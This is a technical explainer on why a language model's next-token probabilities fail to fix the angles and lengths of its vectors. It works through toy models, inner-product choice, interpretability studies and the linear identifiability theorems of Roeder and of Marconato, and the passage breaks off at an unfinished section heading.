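# Non-identifiability of language model representation geometry and the choice of inner product

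## What do angles between a language model's vectors measure?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers. Each list can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry, so it has a length, and any two arrows in the same space have an angle between them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, regularly report these lengths and angles as evidence about meaning. They take a small angle between two concepts as a sign that the model treats them as similar, and a right angle as a sign that it treats them as unrelated. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when several values fit a system's observable behaviour equally well. For a language model, the problem is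 how far its probabilities determine the geometry of its vectors, and which rule for measuring angles makes sense where they do not.

### From text to probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The sequence of tokens so far is the context, x. The model passes the context through a stack of layers, and the last layer outputs a vector with d entries, the hidden state h(x). The model also stores an unembedding vector u(y), with d entries, for each token y in its vocabulary. Training sets u(y), which does not depend on the context.

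To score a token, the model multiplies the hidden state and the token's unembedding vector entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product h(x)·u(y), is the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one.

p(y|x) = exp(h(x)·u(y)) / Σ exp(h(x)·u(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary.

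Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the softmax denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves log p(y|x) − log p(y′|x) = h(x)·(u(y) − u(y′)). So the probabilities depend on the unembedding vectors only through their differences, and much of the research on meaning starts from these differences.

A model with two-dimensional vectors and four tokens is enough to illustrate all of this. Suppose its vocabulary is man, woman, king and queen, and a context such as "Long live the" produces the hidden state (1, 2).

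| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Exponential of logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 |
| woman | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 |
| king | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 |
| queen | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 |

Changing man to woman or king to queen adds (1, 0) to the unembedding vector, so (1, 0) is a natural candidate for a gender direction. Changing man to king or woman to queen adds (0, 1), which is likewise a natural candidate for a royalty direction. The angle between the two directions is 90 degrees.

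### Concepts as directions

Under the linear representation hypothesis, real models are organised in roughly this way, with high-level concepts such as gender, sentiment or the language of a text represented as directions in their vector spaces. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its prominence to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that the difference between the vectors for king and queen is about the same as that between the vectors for man and woman. They count 447 new papers using the term in 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three ideas covered by the term: all word pairs that differ only in the concept differ along one common direction; a linear formula applied to the hidden state recovers the concept;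 and adding a fixed vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output while leaving other concepts alone. The strongest form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. There is a good deal of evidence for the weaker claim that many features are directions, and much of current practice relies on it.

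*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a good example of how researchers use such directions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the vectors that the network computed while processing the stories, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. After some cleaning, this gave them one "emotion vector" per emotion, taken from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

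The researchers compared emotion vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. It was high for fear and anxiety and negative for joy and sadness. They also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. On the 45 emotions for which human ratings were available, the first component correlated with pleasantness at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. To gauge how active an emotion was at a given point in a text, the researchers projected the model's vectors onto that emotion's vector. They also steered the model, which means adding a vector to its internal state to change its behaviour, and set the steering strength as a fraction of the average length, or norm, of the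 vectors in that layer. At a strength of 0.5, the "blissful" vector raised the model's preference score for an activity by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used much the same methods on three openly available models, but studied characters instead of emotions. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed a vector for each role the model successfully expressed. The first principal component of these vectors ran from fantastical characters to ones resembling the default assistant. They also computed an "Assistant Axis" by subtracting the average role vector from the average vector of the unprompted assistant. This axis had a cosine above 0.71 with the first principal component at the middle layer of all three models.

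Sofroniew and colleagues report correlations with human ratings that are large enough to suggest that ordinary angles carry some information about meaning. They found this structure unsurprising and treated it as a sanity check, since a much simpler model applied to the same stories would probably show it too. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, call it surprising that ordinary geometry reflects meaning even some of the time, because nothing in the standard training objective singles that geometry out.

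The softmax formula describes only the final hidden state, as Lee and colleagues stress, but both sets of experiments read vectors from earlier layers. The model processes those vectors further before producing its output, so proofs about the last layer do not automatically apply to them.

### An angle needs a rule for measuring it

School geometry has one way to measure an angle between arrows, and it is easy to forget that it is a choice. The general notion is an inner product, a rule that takes two vectors a and b and returns the number aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric table of numbers with d rows and d columns. The one further requirement is that M be positive definite, meaning that aᵀMa is above zero for every vector a other than zero. Lengths and angles both follow from the rule:

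- The norm, or length, of a is the square root of aᵀMa.
- The cosine of the angle between a and b is aᵀMb divided by the product of their norms.
- Two vectors are orthogonal, at right angles, when aᵀMb is zero.

In the Euclidean case, M is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and aᵀMb is the dot product.

In the toy model, a matrix M with 2 in both diagonal entries and 1 in the other two defines a valid inner product. With this M, the inner product of the gender direction (1, 0) and the royalty direction (0, 1) is 1, and each direction has length √2. The cosine between them is therefore 1/2, so the angle changes from 90 degrees to 60.

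Another inner product, whose matrix has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, keeps the gender and royalty directions at right angles but makes the gender direction twice as long as the royalty direction. It also reduces the angle between the gender direction and the step from man to queen, (1, 1), from 45 degrees to about 27. The principal components change too, because the four unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions under the Euclidean inner product, while gender accounts for 80% of their variance under this one.

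Choosing an inner product means choosing a symmetric matrix, which has d(d + 1)/2 free entries in a d-dimensional space. That is three entries for the toy model and more than eight million for a space of 4,096 dimensions. Most software computes the Euclidean cosine by default. Park and colleagues proposed an inner product suited to a language model's vectors, which they estimate from the spread of the unembedding vectors.

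Some facts about the toy model do not depend on M. The step from man to woman equals the step from king to queen under every inner product, because checking this takes only subtraction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out more generally that none of the hypothesis's common formulations requires an inner product, but much of the usual evidence for it does, since cosines, variances and norms all depend on one. A single study can take the difference between the averages of two groups of vectors, which requires no inner product, and also rank directions by variance, which requires one.

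### Two kinds of vector

An inner product compares two vectors of the same kind, but a logit combines vectors of different kinds. So computing the logit as a dot product does not make the Euclidean inner product the right choice for measuring angles between a model's vectors.

A shopping basket and a price list show the difference. The basket holds 24 eggs and 2 loaves, and the list gives a price per egg and a price per loaf. Multiplying each quantity by its price and adding the results gives the bill, but it makes no sense to add the price list to the basket or to measure the angle between them. They also change in opposite ways when the units change. If the shop starts to count eggs in dozens, the number for eggs in the basket falls from 24 to 2, the price per unit rises twelvefold, and the bill stays the same.

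In a language model, a displacement is the difference between two hidden states, such as those for "He is the" and "She is the", or a steering vector that a researcher adds to a hidden state. It corresponds to a change to the basket. A linear functional corresponds to the price list and maps a hidden state to a number. The standard example is a linear probe, a vector of weights that researchers fit so that its dot product with the hidden state predicts whether some property is present. Differences of unembedding vectors are also linear functionals on hidden states. In the toy model, u(woman) − u(man) = (1, 0), so its dot product with the hidden state is the state's first entry, 1, which is the logarithm of the odds of woman over man.

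Software stores both displacements and functionals as arrays of d numbers, so a researcher can fit a probe and then add its weights to a hidden state as a steering vector. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this common practice a "type mismatch". It works in the toy model, where adding the gender functional (1, 0) to the hidden state gives (2, 2), which multiplies the odds of woman over man, and of queen over king, by 2.72 and leaves the odds of king over man unchanged. Those last odds stay the same because the royalty functional gives zero on the displacement (1, 0), which is true in this model's coordinates but might not be in another's.

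Converting functionals into displacements generally requires an inner product, and a different M gives a different conversion rule. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that gives consistent results under every invertible linear change of coordinates is the useless one that sends every functional to zero.

Computing a logit doesn't require a choice of inner product, because it applies a functional to a hidden state. One of the measurements on Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the same form. Sofroniew and colleagues multiplied their emotion vectors by the unembedding vectors to see which tokens each emotion favours, and found that "desperate" raised the logits of tokens such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". This result doesn't depend on the inner product either, though the calculation skips the layers after the one they read.

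This leaves the right angle between gender and royalty, which isn't explained by the two concepts being independent in the model's output. They are independent because the probability of a female word is 0.731, the probability of a royal one is 0.881, and their product, 0.644, is exactly the probability of queen. This independence comes from the four unembedding vectors forming a parallelogram, with the step from man to queen equal to the gender step plus the royalty step, and a parallelogram need not have right angles. If a model whose gender and royalty steps were not perpendicular could produce the same four probabilities, in this context and in every other, the right angle may be a fact only about the coordinates in which the vectors are written, rather than about the model.

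## How can two models give the same probabilities but different angles?

We can easily build a second model that gives the same probabilities as the toy model but lacks its right angle. Where the toy model computes a hidden state (h₁, h₂) and stores an unembedding vector (u₁, u₂), the second model computes (h₁, h₂ − h₁) and stores (u₁ + u₂, u₂). The hidden state for "Long live the" changes from (1, 2) to (1, 1), and the results for the four tokens are as follows.

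| Token | Old unembedding vector | New unembedding vector | New logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.032 |
| woman | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.087 |
| king | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.237 |
| queen | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.644 |

The logits are still 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the probabilities are unchanged, and gender and royalty are as independent in the output as before. The step from man to woman is still (1, 0), but the step from man to king is now (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45 degrees.

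The two models give the same logits in every context. The second model's logit is h₁(u₁ + u₂) + (h₂ − h₁)u₂. The h₁u₂ terms cancel, leaving h₁u₁ + h₂u₂, which is the first model's logit. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) call two models like these distribution-equivalent, meaning that they give the same next-token probabilities for every context.

### The proof in one line

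The second model is one case of a general recipe. Let A be any invertible matrix with d rows and d columns, meaning that some matrix A⁻¹ undoes it. Write Aᵀ for A with its rows and columns swapped, and A⁻ᵀ for the inverse of Aᵀ. Replace every hidden state h by Ah and every unembedding vector u by A⁻ᵀu. Then

(Ah)·(A⁻ᵀu) = hᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀu = hᵀu = h·u,

because Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ cancel. Every logit keeps its value, for every context and every token. In the example, A has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1).

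Changing the lower-left entry of A can produce any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, not just 45. If the entry is −10 instead of −1, the royalty direction becomes (10, 1) and makes an angle of about 6 degrees with the gender direction. If the entry is 10, the angle is about 174 degrees. The angle can't be exactly 0 or 180 degrees because an invertible matrix never puts two vectors from different lines onto the same line.

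Park and colleagues point out that a language model's training objective depends on the vectors only through the softmax probabilities. The objective therefore has the same value for both toy models, and collecting more text wouldn't help distinguish between them.

The problem is older than large language models. Word embeddings, which assign a fixed vector to each word, have the same freedom when they are fitted using only dot products between two sets of vectors. In *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) pointed out that the fitting criterion is invariant to a larger class of transformations than the test scores researchers use to evaluate the embeddings. One embedding may therefore score higher than another on a word task largely because the fitting procedure happened to return a different one of many equally good solutions.

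For one popular embedding method, *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) counts K × K degrees of freedom of this kind, where K is the dimension of the vectors, and removes them by fixing K of the vectors in advance. This makes the numbers from separate fits comparable, but the choice of what to fix is a convention. In the toy model, with man held at (0, 0), we could fix woman at (1, 0) and king at (0, 1), which would guarantee a 90-degree angle between gender and royalty. Fixing king at (1, 1) instead would guarantee a 45-degree angle, with the same probabilities.

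### Adding the same vector to every token

Adding the same vector s to every unembedding vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend on these vectors only through their differences. Every logit in a given context changes by the same amount, h·s.

In the original toy model, setting s = (−1/2, −1/2) changes the vector for woman to (1/2, −1/2) and the vector for king to (−1/2, 1/2). The two vectors were at right angles and now point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity falls from 0 to −1. With s = (100, 100), it would be above 0.9999. Cosines between raw unembedding vectors are therefore even less informative than cosines between concept directions, because a shift alone can change them. The shift cancels when one vector is subtracted from another, so woman minus man is (1, 0) for any s.

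For this reason, Marconato and colleagues choose one token as a pivot and work with every other token's difference from it. The toy model is already in this form, with man as the pivot. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) uses both freedoms to treat tokens and contexts as points in one shared space. It subtracts a constant from the unembedding vectors and applies a matrix to them, with the matching change to the hidden states.

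In the model described so far, adding the same vector b to every hidden state generally changes the probabilities, because it adds b·u(y) to the logit of y, and this amount generally differs from token to token. In the original toy model, adding (1, 0) raises the logits of woman and queen by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. Some models also have an output bias, a stored number added to each token's logit. Lowering the biases of woman and queen by 1 would then cancel the change. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) includes models with this bias. Without a bias, the two kinds of change that preserve the probabilities combine into h → Ah and u → A⁻ᵀu + s. The paper also proves that no other changes preserve them when the hidden states and the unembedding differences each span the whole space.

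### How each object transforms

A researcher who moves from one toy model to the other has to convert steering vectors, probes and inner products as well as hidden states and unembedding vectors. The rule for converting each of the first three follows from what must stay the same.

After the rewriting, a displacement v = h₂ − h₁ is Ah₂ − Ah₁, so v becomes Av.

The functional w′ that replaces a linear functional w must have the same value on the new hidden state Ah as w had on the old state h. So w′·(Ah) = w·h for every h, which requires Aᵀw′ = w, or w′ = A⁻ᵀw. Unembedding differences are functionals, so they transform the same way, and the constant s cancels in the subtraction.

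If an inner product on functionals has matrix M, its value aᵀMb should stay the same when a and b become A⁻ᵀa and A⁻ᵀb. The new matrix M′ must therefore satisfy A⁻¹M′A⁻ᵀ = M, which gives M′ = AMAᵀ. The same calculation for an inner product on displacements with matrix N gives N′ = A⁻ᵀNA⁻¹.

| Object | Rule | First toy model | Second toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement that changes only gender | Av | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
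| Gender functional | A⁻ᵀw | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Royalty functional | A⁻ᵀw | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Inner product on functionals | AMAᵀ | rows (1, 0), (0, 1) | rows (1, −1), (−1, 2) |
| Inner product on displacements | A⁻ᵀNA⁻¹ | rows (1, 0), (0, 1) | rows (2, 1), (1, 1) |

In the first toy model, the gender functional and the displacement that changes only gender are the same pair of numbers, so adding a gender probe's weights to the hidden state changes only gender. In the second model, they differ. Adding the correct displacement, (1, −1), to the hidden state (1, 1) gives (2, 0), which multiplies the odds of woman over man by 2.72 and leaves the odds of king over man unchanged, as before. Adding the functional, (1, 0), gives (2, 1), which multiplies both odds by 2.72. Adding the probe's weights therefore changes royalty as well as gender in the second model, even though the two models give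 the same probabilities when no one intervenes on their hidden states.

The rule for M also explains the change in angle. If the researcher replaces the identity matrix with the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), gender and royalty are still perpendicular in the second model and still have length 1. The 45 degrees appear because the usual software computes a plain dot product again after the vectors have changed. That dot product gives the same values as measuring the original vectors with the matrix A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ, whose rows in the example are (1, 1) and (1, 2).

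Every positive definite matrix has the form A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ for some A, so choosing coordinates is nearly equivalent to choosing an inner product. The difference is rotation, which changes the coordinates without affecting any Euclidean angle or length. Rotations account for d(d − 1)/2 of the d² free parameters in A, and the remaining d(d + 1)/2 match the number in an inner product. Park and colleagues use this equivalence in their experiments. After choosing an inner product, they transform the vectors so that the ordinary dot product reproduces it, which lets them use standard Euclidean tools.

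### No fixed inner product survives

No fixed matrix M gives the same results in every distribution-equivalent model. Yao and colleagues give a short proof of this for the query and key vectors in a transformer's attention layers, and the same algebra applies at the output.

No fixed matrix M defines an inner product aᵀMb of unembedding differences a and b that keeps its value under every invertible change of coordinates. One such change multiplies every unembedding difference by 2 and divides every hidden state by 2. It turns aᵀMb into (2a)ᵀM(2b) = 4aᵀMb, which equals aᵀMb only if aᵀMb is zero. If that holds for all a and b, M is the zero matrix, which gives every vector length zero and so doesn't define an inner product.

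Scaling everything by c doesn't change angles, so this proof rules out only invariant lengths. The proof for angles uses two nonzero vectors, a and b, that are perpendicular under a given inner product. Such vectors exist in any space of two or more dimensions. Some invertible map leaves a unchanged and sends b to a + b, which changes the inner product of the two vectors from zero to aᵀMa, which is positive. So no fixed inner product preserves even right angles under every invertible map. The second toy model uses this construction, with gender as a and royalty as b.

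The solution is to let M depend on the model. If the method for computing M gives AMAᵀ when the model is rewritten with A, angles and lengths are the same in every rewriting. Yao and colleagues construct a distance of this type between key vectors, which measures how much the attention logits change, in mean square over the queries that actually occur, when one key replaces another. The same idea works at the output, where the squared length of an unembedding difference a can be defined as the average of (h·a)² over a set of contexts. This is the average squared log-odds between two tokens, which can be computed from the probabilities alone. Here M is the average of hhᵀ, and replacing h by Ah changes it to the average of AhhᵀAᵀ, which equals AMAᵀ.

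Park and colleagues' estimate instead uses the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which describes how the vectors spread across the vocabulary. This estimate also follows the rule. It is 4 times the identity in the first toy model and 4 times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) in the second. Gender and royalty are perpendicular under it in both. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another inner product, designed to make a set of basic units of representation, called atoms, perpendicular to one another and equal in length.

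These recipes can give different angles. Suppose the toy model is run on just two contexts, equally often, with hidden states (1, 2) and (2, 1). The angle between gender and royalty is then about 37 degrees under the inner product built from hidden states and 90 degrees under the one built from the vocabulary. Each recipe gives the same angle in both toy models, so the result doesn't depend on the coordinates, but a researcher still needs some other reason to choose between the recipes.

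### What training might prefer

All of this concerns what the output distribution determines. Training a network is a physical process that ends at one particular set of weights, and it could favour some coordinates over others even though the probabilities do not. (The architecture also restricts which matrices A a real transformer can absorb into its weights.)

Weight decay, a common addition to the training objective that penalises the sum of the squared weights, could favour one of two models that give the same probabilities. The squared entries of the unembedding vectors add up to 4 in the first toy model and 8 in the second, so this part of the penalty favours the first. Subtracting the average unembedding vector from the first model's vectors would lower the sum to 2. Park and colleagues' observation that the objective depends only on probabilities holds for the prediction loss but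 not for weight decay.

The training algorithm could also matter. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Caples describes work at Anthropic on why some dimensions of a transformer's vectors are larger or more important than theory predicts. The researchers ruled out several other causes and were left with Adam, a widely used training algorithm that normalises its updates separately for each channel and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. This explanation is a hypothesis, and Caples reports it second-hand. Even if it is right, a preference for certain axes doesn't show that Euclidean angles between concepts reflect meaning.

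Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network's geometry is a fact about that network's weights. They argue that attributing it to anything more general than those weights requires evidence that the same geometry reappears across random seeds and training runs, and that researchers rarely provide this evidence.

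## Is an invertible linear map the only freedom left?

Multiplying the hidden states by A and the unembedding vectors by A⁻ᵀ gives a large family of distribution-equivalent models, but there could be others outside the family. A network's layers can compute very complicated functions of the context, so a second model might produce the same probabilities from hidden states that are a nonlinear transformation of the first model's, which no matrix could undo. This would be worse for interpretability than a change of angles. Multiplication by A keeps straight lines straight, so a concept that is a direction in one model is still a direction in the other, but after a nonlinear transformation the concept may no longer correspond to a single direction.

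*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that no such second model exists, under a fairly mild condition, if the model applies a softmax to dot products of two learned vectors. The language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT do this, as do many image classifiers. The word-embedding method word2vec is not covered, because it applies an extra nonlinear function to the dot product.

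The theorem concerns the functions that turn contexts into hidden states and tokens into unembedding vectors. It doesn't determine the weights inside the network, and no theorem of this kind could, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function.

### The proof

Suppose two models with d-dimensional vectors give the same probability to every token after every context. The first model has hidden states h and unembedding vectors u, and the second has h′ and u′.

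1. Pick two tokens, a and b. The two models agree on both probabilities, so they agree on the ratio: p(a|x)/p(b|x) = p′(a|x)/p′(b|x).
2. The softmax denominators cancel, so taking logarithms leaves (u(a) − u(b))·h(x) = (u′(a) − u′(b))·h′(x).
3. Do the same for d pairs of tokens. Write the first model's d differences side by side as the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's, in the same order, as the columns of L′. The d equations become one: Lᵀh(x) = L′ᵀh′(x).
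4. Suppose that in each model the d differences are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then L and L′ are invertible, and h′(x) = L′⁻ᵀLᵀh(x).

So h′(x) = Ah(x), with A = L′⁻ᵀLᵀ. Because A depends only on unembedding vectors, which don't vary with the context, the same matrix maps h(x) to h′(x) for every context x, however complicated the networks that compute these hidden states.

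The two toy models from the previous section make a good check. For the pairs woman and man, and king and man, L is the identity matrix and L′ has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The formula gives an A with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which is the matrix that produced the second toy model. Using queen instead of king gives the same answer. (The 2020 text drops a transpose in the line where it names A. Without the transpose, the toy matrix would send the hidden state (1, 2) to (−1, 2) instead of (1, 1).)

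The unembedding vectors take one more step. Fix a pivot token y₀ and substitute Ah(x) for h′(x) in the equation from step 2:

(u(y) − u(y₀))·h(x) = (u′(y) − u′(y₀))·Ah(x) = Aᵀ(u′(y) − u′(y₀))·h(x).

If the hidden states span the whole space, two linear functionals that agree on all of them are equal. Hence u′(y) − u′(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ(u(y) − u(y₀)), and rearranging gives u′(y) = A⁻ᵀu(y) + s, where the vector s is the same for every token.

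Roeder and colleagues' appendix wrongly omits the constant s from this half of the result. Adding one vector to every token's unembedding never changes the probabilities, so the theorem has to allow for it. Their proof loses s when they delete a column from a matrix. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner proof that keeps it. The corrected theorem leaves exactly the freedom described in the previous section.

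### The diversity condition

The proof requires the vectors to vary enough for the matrices to be invertible. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. In Marconato and colleagues' version, the hidden states and the differences between unembedding vectors must each span the whole d-dimensional space.

A model needs at least d + 1 tokens to meet this condition. With d + 1 tokens, one can serve as the pivot and the others supply d differences. With d tokens, at most d − 1 differences are independent, because every other difference is a combination of those taken from the pivot. The hidden state can then move in at least one direction without changing any probability. If the toy vocabulary contained only man and woman, the single difference would be (1, 0), and the second entry of the hidden state would not affect the output.

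Language models rarely have too few tokens to satisfy the condition. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, as Nielsen and colleagues point out, and its vectors have on the order of a thousand dimensions. But an image classifier with ten labels can satisfy the condition only if its last layer has at most nine dimensions.

Having enough tokens doesn't guarantee diversity, since 50,000 vectors could all lie in a lower-dimensional slice of the space. Roeder and colleagues argue that this has probability zero because training starts from random weights. The argument is convincing for the starting weights but less so for the trained ones, which have moved in response to data, and the paper doesn't prove that training can't move the vectors into such a slice. For a particular model, a researcher can check directly by computing the rank of the unembedding differences and of a sample of hidden states.

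Checking one of the two models for diversity is also enough. Nielsen and colleagues assume diversity only for the first model, and get h(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀh′(x) by inverting only L. The first model's hidden states span d dimensions, and multiplying by a matrix of rank below d could not produce them. L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ must therefore be invertible, so the second model is diverse too.

Their version of the condition is slightly stricter about hidden states, as it requires d independent differences between hidden states rather than d independent hidden states. This matters for models with an output bias. Roeder and colleagues handle the bias by appending a 1 to each hidden state and each token's bias to its unembedding vector. Differences between these longer hidden states always have a 0 in the extra entry, so they can't span the longer space, although the states themselves can. Requiring only independent hidden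 states is enough if the proof first subtracts a pivot token, as above. The matrix must then keep the extra entry equal to 1, so it acts on the remaining entries as h′ = Ah + b. The output bias therefore allows the hidden states to be shifted by b.

The condition comes from nonlinear independent component analysis, a branch of statistics about recovering hidden source signals from nonlinear mixtures of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues showed in 2018 that certain models, trained to tell true pairings of data from false ones, recover these sources up to a linear map and a shift. Roeder and colleagues adapted the proof to models with no assumptions about how sources generate the data.

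### A component that never reaches the logits

Without diversity, hidden states can change nonlinearly while the probabilities stay the same. For example, we can add a third dimension to the toy model. The third entry of each hidden state is the number of tokens in the context, and the third entry of every unembedding vector is 5, so man becomes (0, 0, 5), woman (1, 0, 5), king (0, 1, 5) and queen (1, 1, 5). "Long live the" has three tokens, so its hidden state is now (1, 2, 3). The third entry adds 5 × 3 = 15 to all four logits, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

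Now build another model that is identical except that it stores the square of the number of tokens.

| Context | Hidden state with the count | Hidden state with its square |
|---|---|---|
| "Long live the" | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 9) |
| A context of four tokens | (2, 1, 4) | (2, 1, 16) |
| A context of seven tokens | (3, 3, 7) | (3, 3, 49) |

The two models give the same probabilities in every context, but no matrix converts the first model's hidden states into the second's. In the first model, the third hidden state is the sum of the other two. Multiplying by a matrix preserves sums, so the third hidden state in the second model would have to be (1, 2, 9) + (2, 1, 16) = (3, 3, 25), but it is (3, 3, 49).

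Squaring is only one possibility. The third entry is the only one that doesn't affect the output, so it could be any function of the context, or a random number, without changing the value of the training objective. But it has a large effect on Euclidean measurements. The cosine similarity between the hidden states for the first two contexts is 0.93 with the count as the third entry, 0.99 with its square, and 0.80 with the third entry left out.

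Marconato and colleagues give a similar two-dimensional example. Its three tokens have unembedding vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The differences between these vectors all lie along the second axis, so adding a cosine wave to the first entry of the hidden state does not change any probabilities.

### The part that does

To describe the freedom in models like these, Marconato and colleagues separate what contributes to the logits from what doesn't. Let H be the space that the hidden states span and U the space that the unembedding differences span. Write P_H for the orthogonal projection onto H, which sends each vector to the nearest point of H, and P_U for the projection onto U. Their two subspaces, in script here because the plain letters already stand for inner products, are:

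- ℳ, the result of projecting U onto H. In the paper's terms, this is the image of P_H P_U.
- 𝒩, the result of projecting H onto U. The paper defines it as the orthogonal complement of the kernel of P_H P_U, the kernel being the set of vectors that P_H P_U sends to zero.

Projecting a hidden state onto ℳ and an unembedding difference onto 𝒩 does not change their dot product, so the probabilities depend only on these projections.

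ℳ and 𝒩 always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. It equals the dimension of H minus the dimension of the part of H on which every unembedding difference gives zero. Suppose the three-dimensional toy model has another context, five tokens long, with hidden state (1, 2, 5). The hidden states then span all three dimensions, but the unembedding differences span only the plane of the first two axes, so ℳ and 𝒩 are both that plane and the effective complexity is 2.

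Waste can occur on both sides at once, as in the paper's first example, where H is the plane of axes 1 and 2 and U is the plane of axes 1 and 3. P_H keeps entries 1 and 2 of a vector and sets entry 3 to zero, while P_U keeps entries 1 and 3 and sets entry 2 to zero. Applying both leaves only entry 1, so ℳ and 𝒩 are both the first axis, and the effective complexity is 1 in a three-dimensional model. The paper gives this answer too, but it misprints P_U as the projection onto axes 2 and 3, which would make ℳ and 𝒩 the second axis.

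In these examples ℳ and 𝒩 both equal the overlap of H and U, but this isn't true in general. Suppose that in a two-dimensional model every hidden state lies on the horizontal axis and every unembedding difference lies on the 45-degree diagonal. The two lines meet only at zero but aren't orthogonal, so ℳ is the horizontal axis, 𝒩 is the diagonal, and the effective complexity is 1.

An orthogonal projection uses right angles, so the definition of ℳ depends on the Euclidean inner product. In the three-dimensional toy model, the idle direction is (0, 0, 1), and ℳ is the plane perpendicular to it. If we rewrite the model with a matrix that leaves the first two axes alone and sends (0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 1), the idle direction becomes (1, 0, 1). The matrix sends the old ℳ to itself, but that plane is not perpendicular to the new idle direction. The idle directions don't depend on an inner product,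 because they are the directions in H on which all unembedding differences give zero. The effective complexity doesn't either, because it is only a count. The choice of which plane to call the useful part of the hidden state, once the idle directions have been set aside, remains a convention.

### The general theorem

Two models, possibly with different numbers of dimensions, are extended-linearly equivalent if they satisfy two requirements. Their effective complexities must be equal, and an invertible linear map must connect the useful parts of their vectors. In symbols, there must be matrices B and C, taking ℳ′ onto ℳ and 𝒩′ onto 𝒩 without losing any dimensions, such that for every context x and token y

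P_ℳ h(x) = B P_ℳ′ h′(x),

P_𝒩 (u(y) − u(y₀)) = C P_𝒩′ (u′(y) − u′(y₀)),

and BᵀC = P_ℳ′ P_𝒩′.

Theorem 5 of Marconato and colleagues states that two models give the same next-token probabilities for every context if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent.

To prove the "if" half, we multiply the two equations together and use the condition on BᵀC. This turns the first model's dot product into the second's, so every log-odds is the same in both models.

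The "only if" half follows Roeder and colleagues' proof up to step 3, with enough tokens for the differences to span U in one model and U′ in the other. The matrices may no longer be invertible, so Marconato and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible and gives zero where it can't. This gives a linear map from ℳ′ to ℳ, and swapping the models gives one from ℳ to ℳ′. Each map must cover its whole target. A linear map can't cover a space with more dimensions than the one it starts from, so ℳ and ℳ′ have the same dimension.

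If one model satisfies the diversity condition and both have d dimensions, ℳ and 𝒩 are the whole space and the projections are the identity. The last condition becomes BᵀC = I, so C is the inverse transpose of B, and the result reduces to Roeder and colleagues' theorem.

The general version also applies to models with different numbers of dimensions, which the earlier one couldn't compare. For example, the original toy model has two dimensions and the one with the token count has three, but they are distribution-equivalent. Here B and C are both the matrix that adds a zero as a third entry.

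Effective complexity is a property of the probabilities, since it is the same in every distribution-equivalent model. It can be computed from a table with a row for each context and a column for each token, where each entry is the log-odds of the token against the pivot in that context. The effective complexity is the rank of this table, which is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. In the toy model, with man as the pivot, the column for queen is the sum of the columns for woman and king, so the rank is 2 however many idle dimensions the vectors have.

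Every distribution of this form therefore has a smallest model, whose dimension equals the distribution's effective complexity, and this model satisfies the diversity condition. Any other model of the same distribution contains a linear copy of the smallest one, plus components that don't affect the output. The probabilities don't constrain how nonlinear those components are, so Marconato and colleagues' conclusions about shared linear properties apply only to the parts inside ℳ and 𝒩.

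### What the theorems assume

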